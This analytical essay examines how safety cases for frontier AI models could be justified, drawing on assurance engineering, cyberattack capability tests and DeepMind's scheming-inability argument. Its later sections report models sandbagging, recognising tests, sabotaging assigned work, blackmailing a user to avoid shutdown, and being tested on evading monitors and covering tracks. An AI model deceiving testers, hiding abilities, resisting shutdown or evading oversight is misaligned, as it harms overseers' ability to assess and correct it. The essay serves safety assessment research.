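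Bloomfield and Rushby set a high standard because assessors need a reason to expect that untested cases will turn out like the tested ones. One of their examples is the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. An engineer can answer that the core does not contain enough fissile material. This answer is much stronger than an estimate that an explosion is unlikely in a core that does contain enough, because it covers every way the reactor could malfunction.

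The example also suggests that "near-complete" may be too strong a demand for some claims. The argument about fissile material depends on one well-understood fact, and someone could make it without knowing how the cooling pumps work. *Understanding* gives a philosophical reason for relaxing the demand. Following Elgin, it holds that engineers understand complex systems through simplified models that are "true enough" for a given purpose, and that a fully detailed account may hide what matters. On this view, an assessor of a frontier model needs an accurate account of whatever the safety claim depends on, and can ignore much of the rest.

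Critics could also point out that much ordinary software falls short of the standard, but that is no reason to lower it for a system that could cause a catastrophe. *Understanding* cites a warning from several US government agencies that investment in producing software has for decades outstripped investment in understanding it, leaving operators unable to verify systems they depend on. The agencies presented this as a problem to fix, and it shows that people often use software without justified confidence.

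In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast their own "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective. The trustworthiness perspective holds that developers can provide some direct assurance for a learned model by analysing, testing or restricting it. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both and describe a spectrum between them. Someone who takes the trustworthiness perspective has to say what the assurance rests on, and for frontier models the usual answer is testing.

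### How far can testing go?

If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule gives it about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. We get about the same figure by counting separate trials and assuming that every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before testing. After n successes in a row, the chance of n more is then (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1). For example, a coding agent that has completed fifty tasks safely has a 51/101 chance, or just over half, of completing another fifty safely.

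Testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined life of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about ninety minutes each, so critical failures must occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Establishing such a rate would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with a thousand copies of the system running at once.

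RobotCorp has an easier target, a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 of unacceptable harm over three months. If we treat each three-month period as one trial and start from the same ignorance, the company needs about 10,000 trials without unacceptable harm, which would take a single factory 2,500 years. Software is easy to copy, so in principle the company could run 10,000 agents at once and finish in three months. But each agent would need a realistic factory with people in it, and those people could get hurt. The company could simulate the factories instead, but it would have to show that accidents are as likely in the simulation as in real life. If the supplier updated the model in the meantime, RobotCorp would have tested a version it no longer used.

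Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they know a lot about their software before they test it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if engineers are already 95% confident the software has no critical faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without critical failure likely. Regulators can also approve a few aircraft for a few months and use the experience from those flights to justify the next period, so they don't need assurance for the fleet's whole life on the first day. With both adjustments, 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate.

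A frontier developer could imitate the gradual approval by releasing a model to a few customers first, but obtaining the 95% confidence that makes the method work would be much harder.

### Rushby's formula

Rushby expresses the value of prior confidence in a formula that he takes from work by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo:

psrv(n) = pnf + (1 − pnf) × (1 − pF|f)ⁿ

- psrv(n) is the probability that the system survives n independent uses without failing.
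- pnf is the probability that the system is non-faulty, which measures how confident the assessors are that it contains no faults.
- pF|f is the probability that the system fails on any one use if it does contain faults.
- n is the number of uses, which Rushby calls demands. For an aircraft, one demand might be a complete flight. For a chatbot, it might be a single request.

A system can survive n uses either because it has no faults, in which case it would survive any number of uses, or because it has faults that, by luck, cause no failure in those n uses.

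Suppose a faulty system fails once in every 10,000 uses on average, so pF|f is 0.0001. The table compares a system that assessors have good reason to think is free of faults with one that almost certainly has some:

| Number of uses (n) | psrv(n) if pnf = 0.9 | psrv(n) if pnf = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

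After 1,000 uses the two systems are hard to tell apart, because even the second has a 91% chance of a perfect record. After a million uses, luck adds almost nothing to the chance of survival, which is almost exactly pnf, because (1 − 0.0001)^1,000,000 is less than 10⁻⁴³. A popular chatbot could receive a million requests in a day.

Tests can raise pnf, but only by ruling out faults that cause failures often enough to show up in testing. If testers start with a pnf of 0.01 and know that a faulty system fails once in 10,000 uses, they need about 68,000 uses without failure to raise it to 0.9. If a faulty system fails only once in a million uses, they need about 6.8 million. In practice, nobody knows how often a hidden fault will cause a failure.

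Strigini and Povyakalo dealt with that ignorance by calculating the worst case. According to Rushby, their results show that once pnf is above 0.9, the chance of survival stays well above pnf if more than a tenth of the n uses have already gone without failure. To justify a million uses, then, a developer would need both a pnf above 0.9 and more than 100,000 uses without failure.

The formula also assumes that one use is independent of the next, whereas someone who wants a model to write malware can rephrase the request until a version works and then share that version with others. Failure-free experience with ordinary customers says little about how the model would respond to such a person. (A model that recognises when it is being tested would undermine the assumption in a different way.)

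### What could justify a high pnf?

For conventional software, a fault is a departure from the specification. A frontier model has no full specification, so whether a behavior counts as a fault is often a matter of opinion. Worse, testers usually know of inputs on which a model misbehaves. If those count as faults, the probability that the model is fault-free (pnf) is zero, and it can avoid failure only if its faults happen not to be triggered.

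A developer can reasonably reply that most misbehaviour is harmless. A model that gets a historical date wrong is faulty, but the error has nothing to do with cyber risk. Rushby lets engineers apply the formula to properties other than correctness if they adjust the terms, so the developer could count only critical faults, meaning those that might make the top-level claim false. Then pnf would be the probability that the model has none. This version makes more sense, but the developer still needs evidence for a number like 0.9.

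Rushby's best source of evidence is a track record. He suggests reading a pnf of 0.9 as a prediction that, of ten systems that pass the same evaluation, at most one will ever suffer a critical failure. Civil aviation has a record that can support such a prediction. Its DO-178C guideline lists 71 objectives for Level A software, the most critical kind, and when Rushby wrote in 2020, no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributable to software that met them. He did not count the 737 MAX crashes against this record because, as far as he knew, the software had met its requirements. He therefore recommends that safety cases for critical systems follow successful guidelines and avoid novel arguments.

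Frontier developers cannot take that advice yet, because they have no long-established guideline to follow and a new generation of models may require new evaluations. That older models caused no catastrophe is weak evidence that a more capable one is safe, since the older models may have been unable to cause one. A developer without a track record has to argue from knowledge of the model itself. The two obvious ways to get that knowledge are to study what happens inside the model and to prove mathematically what it can do.

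### What would interpretability have to add?

Interpretability research tries to explain the internal computations that produce a model's outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that it was "currently difficult" to understand in detail how machine-learning components work. That left assessors with methods such as random testing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which gave "very low confidence". The difficulty is practical, so better tools could reduce it.

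Evidence from inside a model would be especially useful because it differs from evidence about the model's behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why with a result from probability theory. Let C be a claim, E₁ the evidence that assessors already have and E₂ a new piece of evidence. Then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)

where P(C | E₁) is the probability of C given E₁, and so on. The left side shows how much the new evidence raises confidence in the claim. It is largest when the new evidence would be surprising given only the old evidence, but expected if the claim were true. After five hundred passed tests, another pass surprises nobody and adds almost nothing. A clean result from an inspection of the model's internals could add more.

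How much a clean inspection should raise confidence depends on how often inspectors miss what they are looking for. Researchers can estimate this with a blind audit, in which one team trains several models, gives some of them a hidden objective, and challenges a second team to work out which ones have it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the auditors find the objective in eight of the ten models that have one and raise a false alarm about one of the ten that do not. They then examine a new model and find nothing. Assessors who had put the chance of a hidden objective at 50% would have expected a clean audit with probability 0.9 if the model had no hidden objective and 0.2 if it had one, or 0.55 overall. The clean audit therefore multiplies their confidence that the model has no hidden objective by 0.9 ÷ 0.55, raising it from 50% to about 82%.

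This is a substantial gain, but an 18% chance of a hidden objective is far too high for a dangerous system. Seven clean audits would reduce the doubt below 1 in 10,000 if each audit's errors were independent of the others. They probably would not be independent if the auditors used the same method every time, because an objective that escaped the method once would be likely to escape it again. The real problem would then be a noetic doubt, even though it looked like a graduated one that more audits could resolve.

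Researchers measured the miss rate on objectives they had planted, but an objective that arose during ordinary training might take a different form. They cannot directly measure the miss rate for those objectives, because they don't know which ordinary models have them.

Even a perfect audit for hidden objectives would cover only part of what a safety case needs. A developer who knew for certain that a model had none would still not know whether it could help an unskilled person write malware. To answer that by studying the model's internals, researchers would have to explain how its abilities arise and why no prompt or tool would produce more of them.

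Partial explanations can also make people overconfident. *Understanding* describes the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Language models can strengthen this illusion because they explain their own answers fluently, even though those explanations may not describe what actually produced the answers. Barrett and colleagues ask decision-makers to show that they understand a safety case by predicting how it would respond to changes, such as a different use or weaker evidence. Interpretability researchers could meet a similar test by predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs before they run it. Successful predictions would support the researchers' explanation of the model but would not show that it was complete.

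### What can formal proof cover?

A formal proof can cover every input at once, which no number of tests can do. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers have used formal methods to verify small neural networks, but not networks on the scale of a language model. Large networks also lack formal specifications, and faster computers would not fix that. To prove that a model gives attackers no significant help, someone would have to turn "significant help" into a mathematical condition on the model's output, but whether that output helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows.

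Proof has limits even when engineers can write the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who pointed out that a proof can at most show that a program satisfies its formal specification, and mathematics cannot settle whether that specification does anything useful. *Understanding* says that proved software would "deliver a massive change in our confidence", but that assessors would still need to ask whether the underlying models are valid, whether engineers have stated the right properties, and whether they can trust the proof tools.

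In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof, called "guaranteed safe AI". They aim to give quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour by combining three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a formal specification of which effects are safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs an associated programme called Safeguarded AI.

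Bloomfield and Rushby treat the proposal as an exception to the weak forms of assurance they found elsewhere. But they object that it addresses only the environment, the safety requirements and verification, which are steps 1, 4 and 7 of their eight. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case, which they regard as the most important and failure-prone parts of the process. They accept that these steps may be implicit in the proposal but want them made explicit.

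Supporters of guaranteed safe AI could build on that concession by arguing that writing a safety specification requires thinking about hazards, and that a checked proof could form the core of an assurance case. They could also say that verification deserves special attention because it is the step that learned models have made difficult. This is a fair defence of the proposal as a research programme, but it does not show that a guarantee would be enough to decide whether to deploy a system. If the 737 MAX software satisfied its requirements, as Rushby believes, a verifier checking it against them would have approved it.

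A more modest option is to prove things about a model's output rather than about the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby describe having a language model write a program and a separate tool try to prove it correct. If the proof fails, the tool may produce a counterexample, which the model uses to try again. RobotCorp could use this method to check that new code never lets a robot arm exceed a certain speed. The proof would hold whether the agent was honest, incompetent or malicious, but it would protect people only from the dangers the company had thought to specify.

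### Understanding the guard instead of the model

The last example points to Bloomfield and Rushby's own solution, which is to put the safety-critical work in a simpler component called a *guard*. A guard monitors a system and steps in when the system leaves a safe region. They compare this to protecting a nuclear reactor, where operators can monitor the core with a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without needing a detailed picture of what is happening inside.

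Automatic emergency braking is an everyday example. It uses a simple sensor and well-understood equations of motion, so according to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers can provide strong assurance for it in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. This assurance doesn't require understanding the rest of the car's driving software. The guard may brake when there is no danger or cause a collision from behind, but its short specification and familiar technology make a high pnf believable.

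Guards are less helpful when the danger is in what a model writes. A guard on a factory robot can measure speed and distance, whereas a guard against cyber misuse has to decide whether code is meant for attack or defence. Bloomfield and Rushby think general-purpose systems can be only "weakly guarded", for very general properties such as ethics and law. A developer might use a second AI model as the guard, but then assessors would have two systems they do not understand. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that using different components in this way would make a system considerably safer but increase confidence in it less, because nobody can simply assume that the components will fail independently.

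Barrett and colleagues ask decision-makers to list what they do not understand and to say whether the decision depends on each item. If it does not, the gap is "felicitous ignorance" and needs no action. RobotCorp's chief executive might not know how the coding agent works, but that would matter little if a simple device reliably stopped the robots before they could hurt anyone.

If the decision does depend on the gap, the decision-maker must close it, rely on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. Relying on others is normal in engineering, and Barrett and colleagues allow it if the decision-maker has defensible grounds for trusting those others. An airline executive who cannot read flight-control code can rely on engineers who can. A decision based on the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk may depend on how the model would respond to requests nobody has tried.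 If the model's developers cannot explain that either, the decision-maker has nobody to rely on.

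## Can every hazard be found when a model can be used for almost anything?

Untried requests are one case of a wider problem, which is that a hazard may be missing from the list. Engineers can answer every doubt they know about, but a critic can always ask how they know they have thought of all the "unknown unknowns". Rushby replies that they can argue that their list is complete, as they would argue for any other claim, but this works better for an aircraft than for a frontier model.

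### Rushby's answer

A safety argument that goes through hazards one by one is deductive only with the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. Completeness is easier to check for a list of components. Engineers might argue that a program will never crash by showing that none of its components will, and they can check that they have included every component because they built the program. Nobody has a similar master list of hazards to check against. Rushby wants assessors to weigh the evidence that the hazard list is complete, such as the method the analysts used, how diligently they applied it, and how effective it has been in the past.

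He writes, "This is not a trick". He argues that an inductive argument contains the same gap, with no rule for how close to deductive it must be, whereas anyone who adds a side-claim has to justify that claim.

The side-claim shows where the doubt belongs in the argument, but only the evidence for the side-claim can remove that doubt. In a mature industry, that evidence may be strong. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965, so nuclear assessors can compare decades of hazard analyses with what later went wrong. Even so, experience does not guarantee a good analysis. Rushby blames the Fukushima meltdown partly on an inappropriate assessment of hazards.

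### What evidence could a frontier developer offer?

A frontier developer can at least choose a recognised method for finding hazards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests two from conventional engineering. In failure modes and effects analysis, analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis, they study the commands and feedback that pass between the parts, and ask when a command would be unsafe. The first method suits systems whose parts fail in known ways, and a model's weights do not. The second is more promising, but analysts need to know what the model will be connected to.

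The developer can also document the analysts' diligence, though diligent people miss things, as RobotCorp's team did when it mapped routes to harm.

Evidence of past effectiveness is the hardest to supply. It would have to show that analysts who used the same method on earlier models listed the hazards that later appeared. Frontier developers have no such record, and a method that worked for a chatbot might fail for an agent that can run programs.

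A developer could try to make up for the missing record by having two teams analyse the same model separately. Suppose the first team lists 40 hazards, the second lists 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are about 50 in total, and the teams have found 46 of them, so about four are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But the calculation assumes that the second team is as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one it found. Two teams that have read the same papers will tend to list the same familiar hazards, and this large overlap will make their lists look more complete than they are, because both teams will also tend to miss the same strange ones.

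Goemans and colleagues present several of their completeness claims as assumptions, without evidence. One is the claim that they have identified all the main reasons a test might understate a model's abilities. They ask how many ways of testing are enough, and call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

Rushby does not claim that his answer carries over unchanged. He writes that assurance depends on considering every contingency, so engineers must be able to know and list them all, as they can for a conventional aircraft. He names three things that make this harder in newer systems: opaque software, imperfectly known surroundings, and interaction with other systems whose properties are unknown. A frontier model can involve all three. He proposes gathering and assessing some of the evidence while the system is running, which he describes as a topic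 for future research.

### Safety belongs to a system in its setting

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a hazard is a way for a system to harm the world around it, so analysts cannot look for hazards without knowing what that world contains. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane.

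The developer of a frontier model usually has no single, known setting to assess, such as a particular aeroplane. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the typical deployment as widespread, with many users interacting with the system in an open-ended way. Many critical systems also have trained operators, whereas anyone might use a public model, and people find uses that its developers never intended.

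Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the companies that build products on a model do the hazard analysis (and the other early steps of safety engineering), because those companies know the setting. This is sensible for a factory robot, but it does not help when somebody uses the model directly to attack a third party, because no such company is involved and the attacker will not do this work.

Makers of self-driving cars face a milder version of the problem. They can define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive safely, and keep the car from driving itself outside them. Barrett and colleagues draw on this idea when they propose adding "contextual doubt" to Assurance 2.0's categories of residual doubt, to cover external factors that greatly affect safety but that a developer cannot control. A model's developer can write similar limits into its terms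 of use, but enforcing them is harder because a model may be unable to verify that a user owns the network they want to test, whereas a car can detect that it has left the motorway.

### What changes after release

A complete list of hazards could become incomplete even if the model's weights don't change. Users can find better prompts, or connect the model to a web browser or to a program that lets it work through a long task in repeated steps. Goemans and colleagues report that tools, supporting software and further training can dramatically improve a model's performance on a task. They recommend that testers keep trying such improvements until the gains become small, and then watch public rankings and technical forums for new ones. But people who discover an improvement may have reasons to keep it secret.

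Another problem is that people who train the model further may have better data than the developer. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a government with a private collection of software vulnerabilities. Its experts might train the model to do things it had seemed unable to do in the developer's tests. Goemans and colleagues propose setting cautious limits on test scores, so that a modest improvement in the outside world would not make the model dangerous.

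A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still refuse to train it on suspicious data, or withdraw it. It loses these options once it releases the weights for anyone to download, because people can copy and share the weights. A plan to take the model offline within seven days, like the one in the cyber example, would no longer work. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight than one for a model that its developer can withdraw.

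Interaction between a model and other automated systems can create hazards that none of them would create alone. Rushby's example is a set of medical devices attached to one patient. The devices can affect one another without exchanging messages, because each may respond to changes that another has caused in the patient's body. Two coding agents that edit the same files could interact similarly, and their developers might have tested each agent thoroughly but never the two together.

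The developer can reassess its safety case whenever it changes the model, but nobody is required to tell it when a customer adds a tool or an attacker finds a better prompt. Monitoring can reveal some of these changes, but usually after people have begun to use them.

### No risk of novel cyberattacks

The template's subclaim C2.2, "The AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", raises all these difficulties. It is a universal negative, meaning that no user, with any tools, will ever get help from the system with a kind of attack that nobody has seen before. Failing to find an example does not prove the claim, though a single one would refute it.

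People establish some universal negatives by checking every case, as engineers can with a list of components, and others by finding a general reason that covers cases they have not imagined. For example, a reactor core cannot produce a nuclear explosion because it lacks the fissile material for one. Nuclear engineers also define a *design basis*, the worst external conditions a plant must withstand, so they need not predict every event that might cause those conditions. For novel cyberattacks, analysts have no complete list of cases and no agreed worst case, and nobody has identified an ingredient that every such attack needs and the model lacks.

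The template illustrates Rushby's move. Goemans and colleagues divide all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and add a side-claim that the two groups cover every possible attack. They point out that this side-claim needs no evidence, because novel attacks are defined as those that are not conventional. But every attack that the analysts failed to foresee falls under C2.2, and the developer still has to show that none of them poses a risk.

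The best available support for C2.2 may be an argument that Goemans and colleagues use for conventional attacks. They advise developers to test at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. By extension, a model that cannot carry out a familiar intrusion probably cannot help anyone invent a new kind. This reasoning could cover attacks that nobody has listed. But it holds only if what is hard for people is also hard for models, which RobotCorp's team doubted, and only while models keep failing the easier tests.

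### How soon an inability argument can expire

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well models carry out a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and covers about twenty machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In results from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

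AISI reported further progress in May, and tested models with openly available weights in July. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a news report on the July tests, gives the leading result:

| Results from | Model | Performance on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Averaged 16 steps and never finished |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 attempts |
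| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open weights) | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 |

Suppose a developer had used Claude Opus 4.6's results to claim that the model could not complete this attack. The claim would have been reasonable but not certain, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time. If the developer had then applied the same reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, without changing any step, the claim would have been false.

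Small differences in the table mean little. The rise from three successes to six between the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview could be luck, since each version had only ten attempts. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Even one success matters for an inability argument, because it shows that the model can do what the developer said it could not.

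The argument can also stop being valid without a new model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's finding that models kept doing better as testers allowed them more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. In its April results, AISI limited each attempt by the leading models to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so "cannot finish" meant only that a model did not finish within that limit. A developer would need another side-claim about how much attackers can afford to spend, and that claim would weaken whenever computing became cheaper.

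Cautious limits on test scores give developers some time. In May, AISI cited results implying that the length of the software tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If abilities relevant to an attack grew at the same rate, a developer that set its limit at a quarter of the dangerous level would have about eight months before a new model reached that level. Open-weight models are not far behind. GLM-5.2 matched a model released less than seven months earlier, so if a developer withdraws its own model, attackers may soon get similar help from an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

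These results undermine the argument that models are too weak at familiar attacks to help with unfamiliar ones. They do not refute C2.2, because they do not show that any model has invented a new kind of attack. They also do not show that a model can break into a well-defended company, because AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker already has a way in.

A developer might instead make a narrower inability claim. The security company Irregular tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, on its own tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The claim that Astra cannot break into such targets would fit those results, but it would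 not cover a hospital with outdated software, and the developer would have to test it again for the next model.

### Narrowing the claim

RobotCorp's safety case shows how a developer or customer can benefit from claiming less. Its top-level claim covers one coding agent at one company for three months. Barrett and colleagues tie the oversight argument to a particular model version, its supporting software and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but cannot add it to the product until the company repeats its checks. RobotCorp therefore does not have to assume that they will stay the same for three months.

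The narrow setting also makes the hazard analysis much easier. Analysts can inspect the robots, interview the staff and trace every route the agent's code takes to a machine. They can also physically limit the robots in ways that work even against hazards nobody has listed. None of this is possible for a model whose users and equipment are unknown.

But narrowing a claim can cause hazards to be missed. Barrett and colleagues allot half of the permitted 1 in 10,000 risk to harm from human malice, a quarter to mistakes without malice or scheming, and a quarter to scheming by the agent. They develop only the scheming part and leave the other two to separate safety cases. The risks can be added up only if every harmful event belongs to exactly one part. The team has a rule for assigning events with several causes but has not tested it. For example, harm from an agent that manipulates an employee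 into helping it could be left out of both the safety case for malice and the one for scheming.

The time limit has a similar weakness, because it covers only the agent's three months of work and the robots will run its code for years. Suspending the agent does not fix faults in robots that customers already own, so RobotCorp still needs physical safeguards and a way to recall products. Even at this scale, the list of hazards has not been shown to be complete. The unresolved doubt about employees changing their behaviour is an objection to the side-claim "All residual risks identified".

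A narrow claim is also hard to reuse. RobotCorp hoped to rely on Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, but it concerned use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight. Barrett and colleagues interpreted the argument's threshold for severe harm as more than $1 billion, at least a hundred times the financial loss RobotCorp was willing to accept.

Customers' claims that their own narrow uses are safe do not together establish that public release is safe. A supplier can state the conditions under which its model is safe, as makers of railway equipment do, and a careful customer can meet them, but someone who wants to misuse the model will ignore them. If the developer limits access to vetted users, it has to show in its safety case that the vetting works and that nobody else can use the model. If it opens the model to everyone, it has to defend C1.1, the claim of no unacceptable cyber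 risk, for users and uses it cannot list.

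## What are test results worth if a model may behave strategically?

Developers mostly defend claims such as C1.1 with tests, assuming that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Engineers can assume this of flight-control software unless somebody has programmed it to detect a test. But a frontier model may recognise a test even though nobody intended it to, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model behaves *strategically* if it adapts its behaviour to whether people are testing or watching it in order to further some aim. For example, it might fail hacking exercises on purpose to hide a skill (*sandbagging*), or behave well until it concludes that nobody is watching.

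### One flaw in all the behavioural evidence

Most noetic defeaters undermine one body of evidence. If engineers test the wrong components, those tests are worthless, but they can still test the right ones, and their code reviews are still useful. Strategic behaviour undermines everything a developer learns by observing the model. Suppose hacking exercises, a red team and a trial with a few customers all suggest that a model cannot carry out an intrusion. This agreement would normally give assessors more confidence, but a model that hid the skill whenever someone might be watching would produce the same results.

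Rushby recommends a measure of the weight of evidence that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim devised:

(P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)) ÷ (P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C))

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | ¬C) is the probability of seeing it if C is false. Rushby uses these probabilities because people find it easier to estimate how likely an observation is given a claim than how likely a claim is given an observation. The measure calculated from them lies between −1 and 1. It is near zero when the evidence is about as likely either way, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim.

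Let C be "The model cannot carry out an intrusion on its own", and let E be a record of failed exercises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without the skill would produce that record 95% of the time, and a model with the skill would produce it 20% of the time, through bad luck or poor prompting. The measure is then 0.75 ÷ 1.15, or 0.65, which is substantial support. Now suppose assessors think that a skilled model would probably fail on purpose, and they raise the 20% to 93%. The measure falls to 0.02 ÷ 1.88, or 0.01. The two results differ only because the assessors changed their view of how a skilled model would behave, and they cannot tell from the test record which view is right.

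### Why more tests stop helping

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of repeated testing. Before testing, assessors think a model has a 90% chance of being safe, an 8% chance of being openly unsafe, and a 2% chance of being strategically unsafe. A safe model passes every test. An openly unsafe model has a 50% chance of passing each test. A strategically unsafe model also passes every test, because it recognises each one and behaves safely during it.

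| Tests passed in a row | Safe | Openly unsafe | Strategically unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 97.8% | Below 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 97.8% | Almost zero | 2.2% |

The first five passes have a weight of 0.63 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure because they almost rule out an openly unsafe model. The next five have a weight of only 0.06, since nearly all of the remaining doubt is about a strategically unsafe model, which would pass them anyway. No number of passes raises confidence that the model is safe above 97.8%. The probability that it is strategically unsafe even rises slightly, because the passes rule out open unsafety but not strategic behavior.

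The ceiling on confidence that the model is safe is the initial probability of a safe model divided by the combined initial probability of a safe and a strategically unsafe one, here 0.90 ÷ 0.92. To bring the final doubt below 1 in 10,000, assessors would need to start with about a 0.009% probability of strategic behaviour, rather than 2%. They cannot get that figure from these tests because safe and strategic models perform identically on them.

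Assuming that a strategic model never slips is pessimistic. If it failed one test in a hundred, at random, then 100 passes would raise confidence to 99.2%, and 500 would raise it to almost 99.99%. A developer could then gradually reduce the remaining doubt by running more tests. However, a model's slips would probably not be random. A model that easily recognises one kind of test will tend to recognise the next test of that kind too, so the developer would need tests that differ in the features that reveal them as tests, without knowing what those features are.

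### How far is the worry borne out?

Researchers usually detect evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A developer therefore cannot assume that a rate measured early in training will hold for the finished model.

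Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini models sometimes sabotaged their assigned work, at rates of up to 8% when an auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. The paper attributes much of this to excessive role-playing, in which the models correctly recognised a scenario as fictional and played the misaligned AI it seemed to call for. Another cause was excessive goal-seeking, in which a model pursued its assigned goal and neglected unstated limits. The paper also reports more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5.

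The post observes that evaluation awareness sometimes made the models act more safely and sometimes less safely, and a reader's comment asks which effect is larger. If awareness always improved behaviour, assessors making a safety case could treat good results as an upper limit on how safely the model behaves and add a margin. If it can also make behaviour worse, a bad result may exaggerate the danger, and nobody knows in which direction to correct the score. Evaluation awareness can also spoil a test without any strategic behaviour, as when a model is playing a part and has no hidden aim.

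In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. This weakens the main method of measuring evaluation awareness. If a model's reasoning mentions testing less often, the model may be recognising fewer tests, or it may be recognising just as many without showing it in its reasoning.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four further failures in frontier models working as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A year earlier, they reported experimental scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. These results show that a model can take harmful actions its developer never wanted, but not that it would also conceal this tendency from every test, which is what the 2% in the calculation stands for.

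### Google DeepMind's attempt to rule it out

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to defeat this defeater. They did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good aims. They argued that it was not capable enough to *scheme*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Their top-level claim is that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and it rests on two premises:

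- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness (knowing facts about itself and its surroundings, and being able to use them).
- The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows deductively, so any doubt has to concern the premises. To support the first, Phuong and colleagues compared the model to an employee. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled insiders from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They considered how a model might do severe harm from inside a company by sabotaging code, sabotaging research or distorting people's decisions. To support the second premise, they relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. A low score supports the safety claim because it suggests that the model lacks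 the ability.

A team led by Stephen Barrett examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Its six members each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little input from DeepMind. They weighed each group of tests by asking whether the results would be more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it:

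| Test | What it involves | Reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Covering tracks | Concealing an action from start to finish | Among the best evidence, because it combines several skills |
| Classifier evasion | Getting past an active monitor | Among the best evidence |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Covert action over a long task | Limited, because poor planning could also explain failure |
| Oversight pattern | Evading oversight | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |
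| Decision sabotage | Influencing a person's decision | Weak evidence against the claim; a test of persuasion more than stealth |
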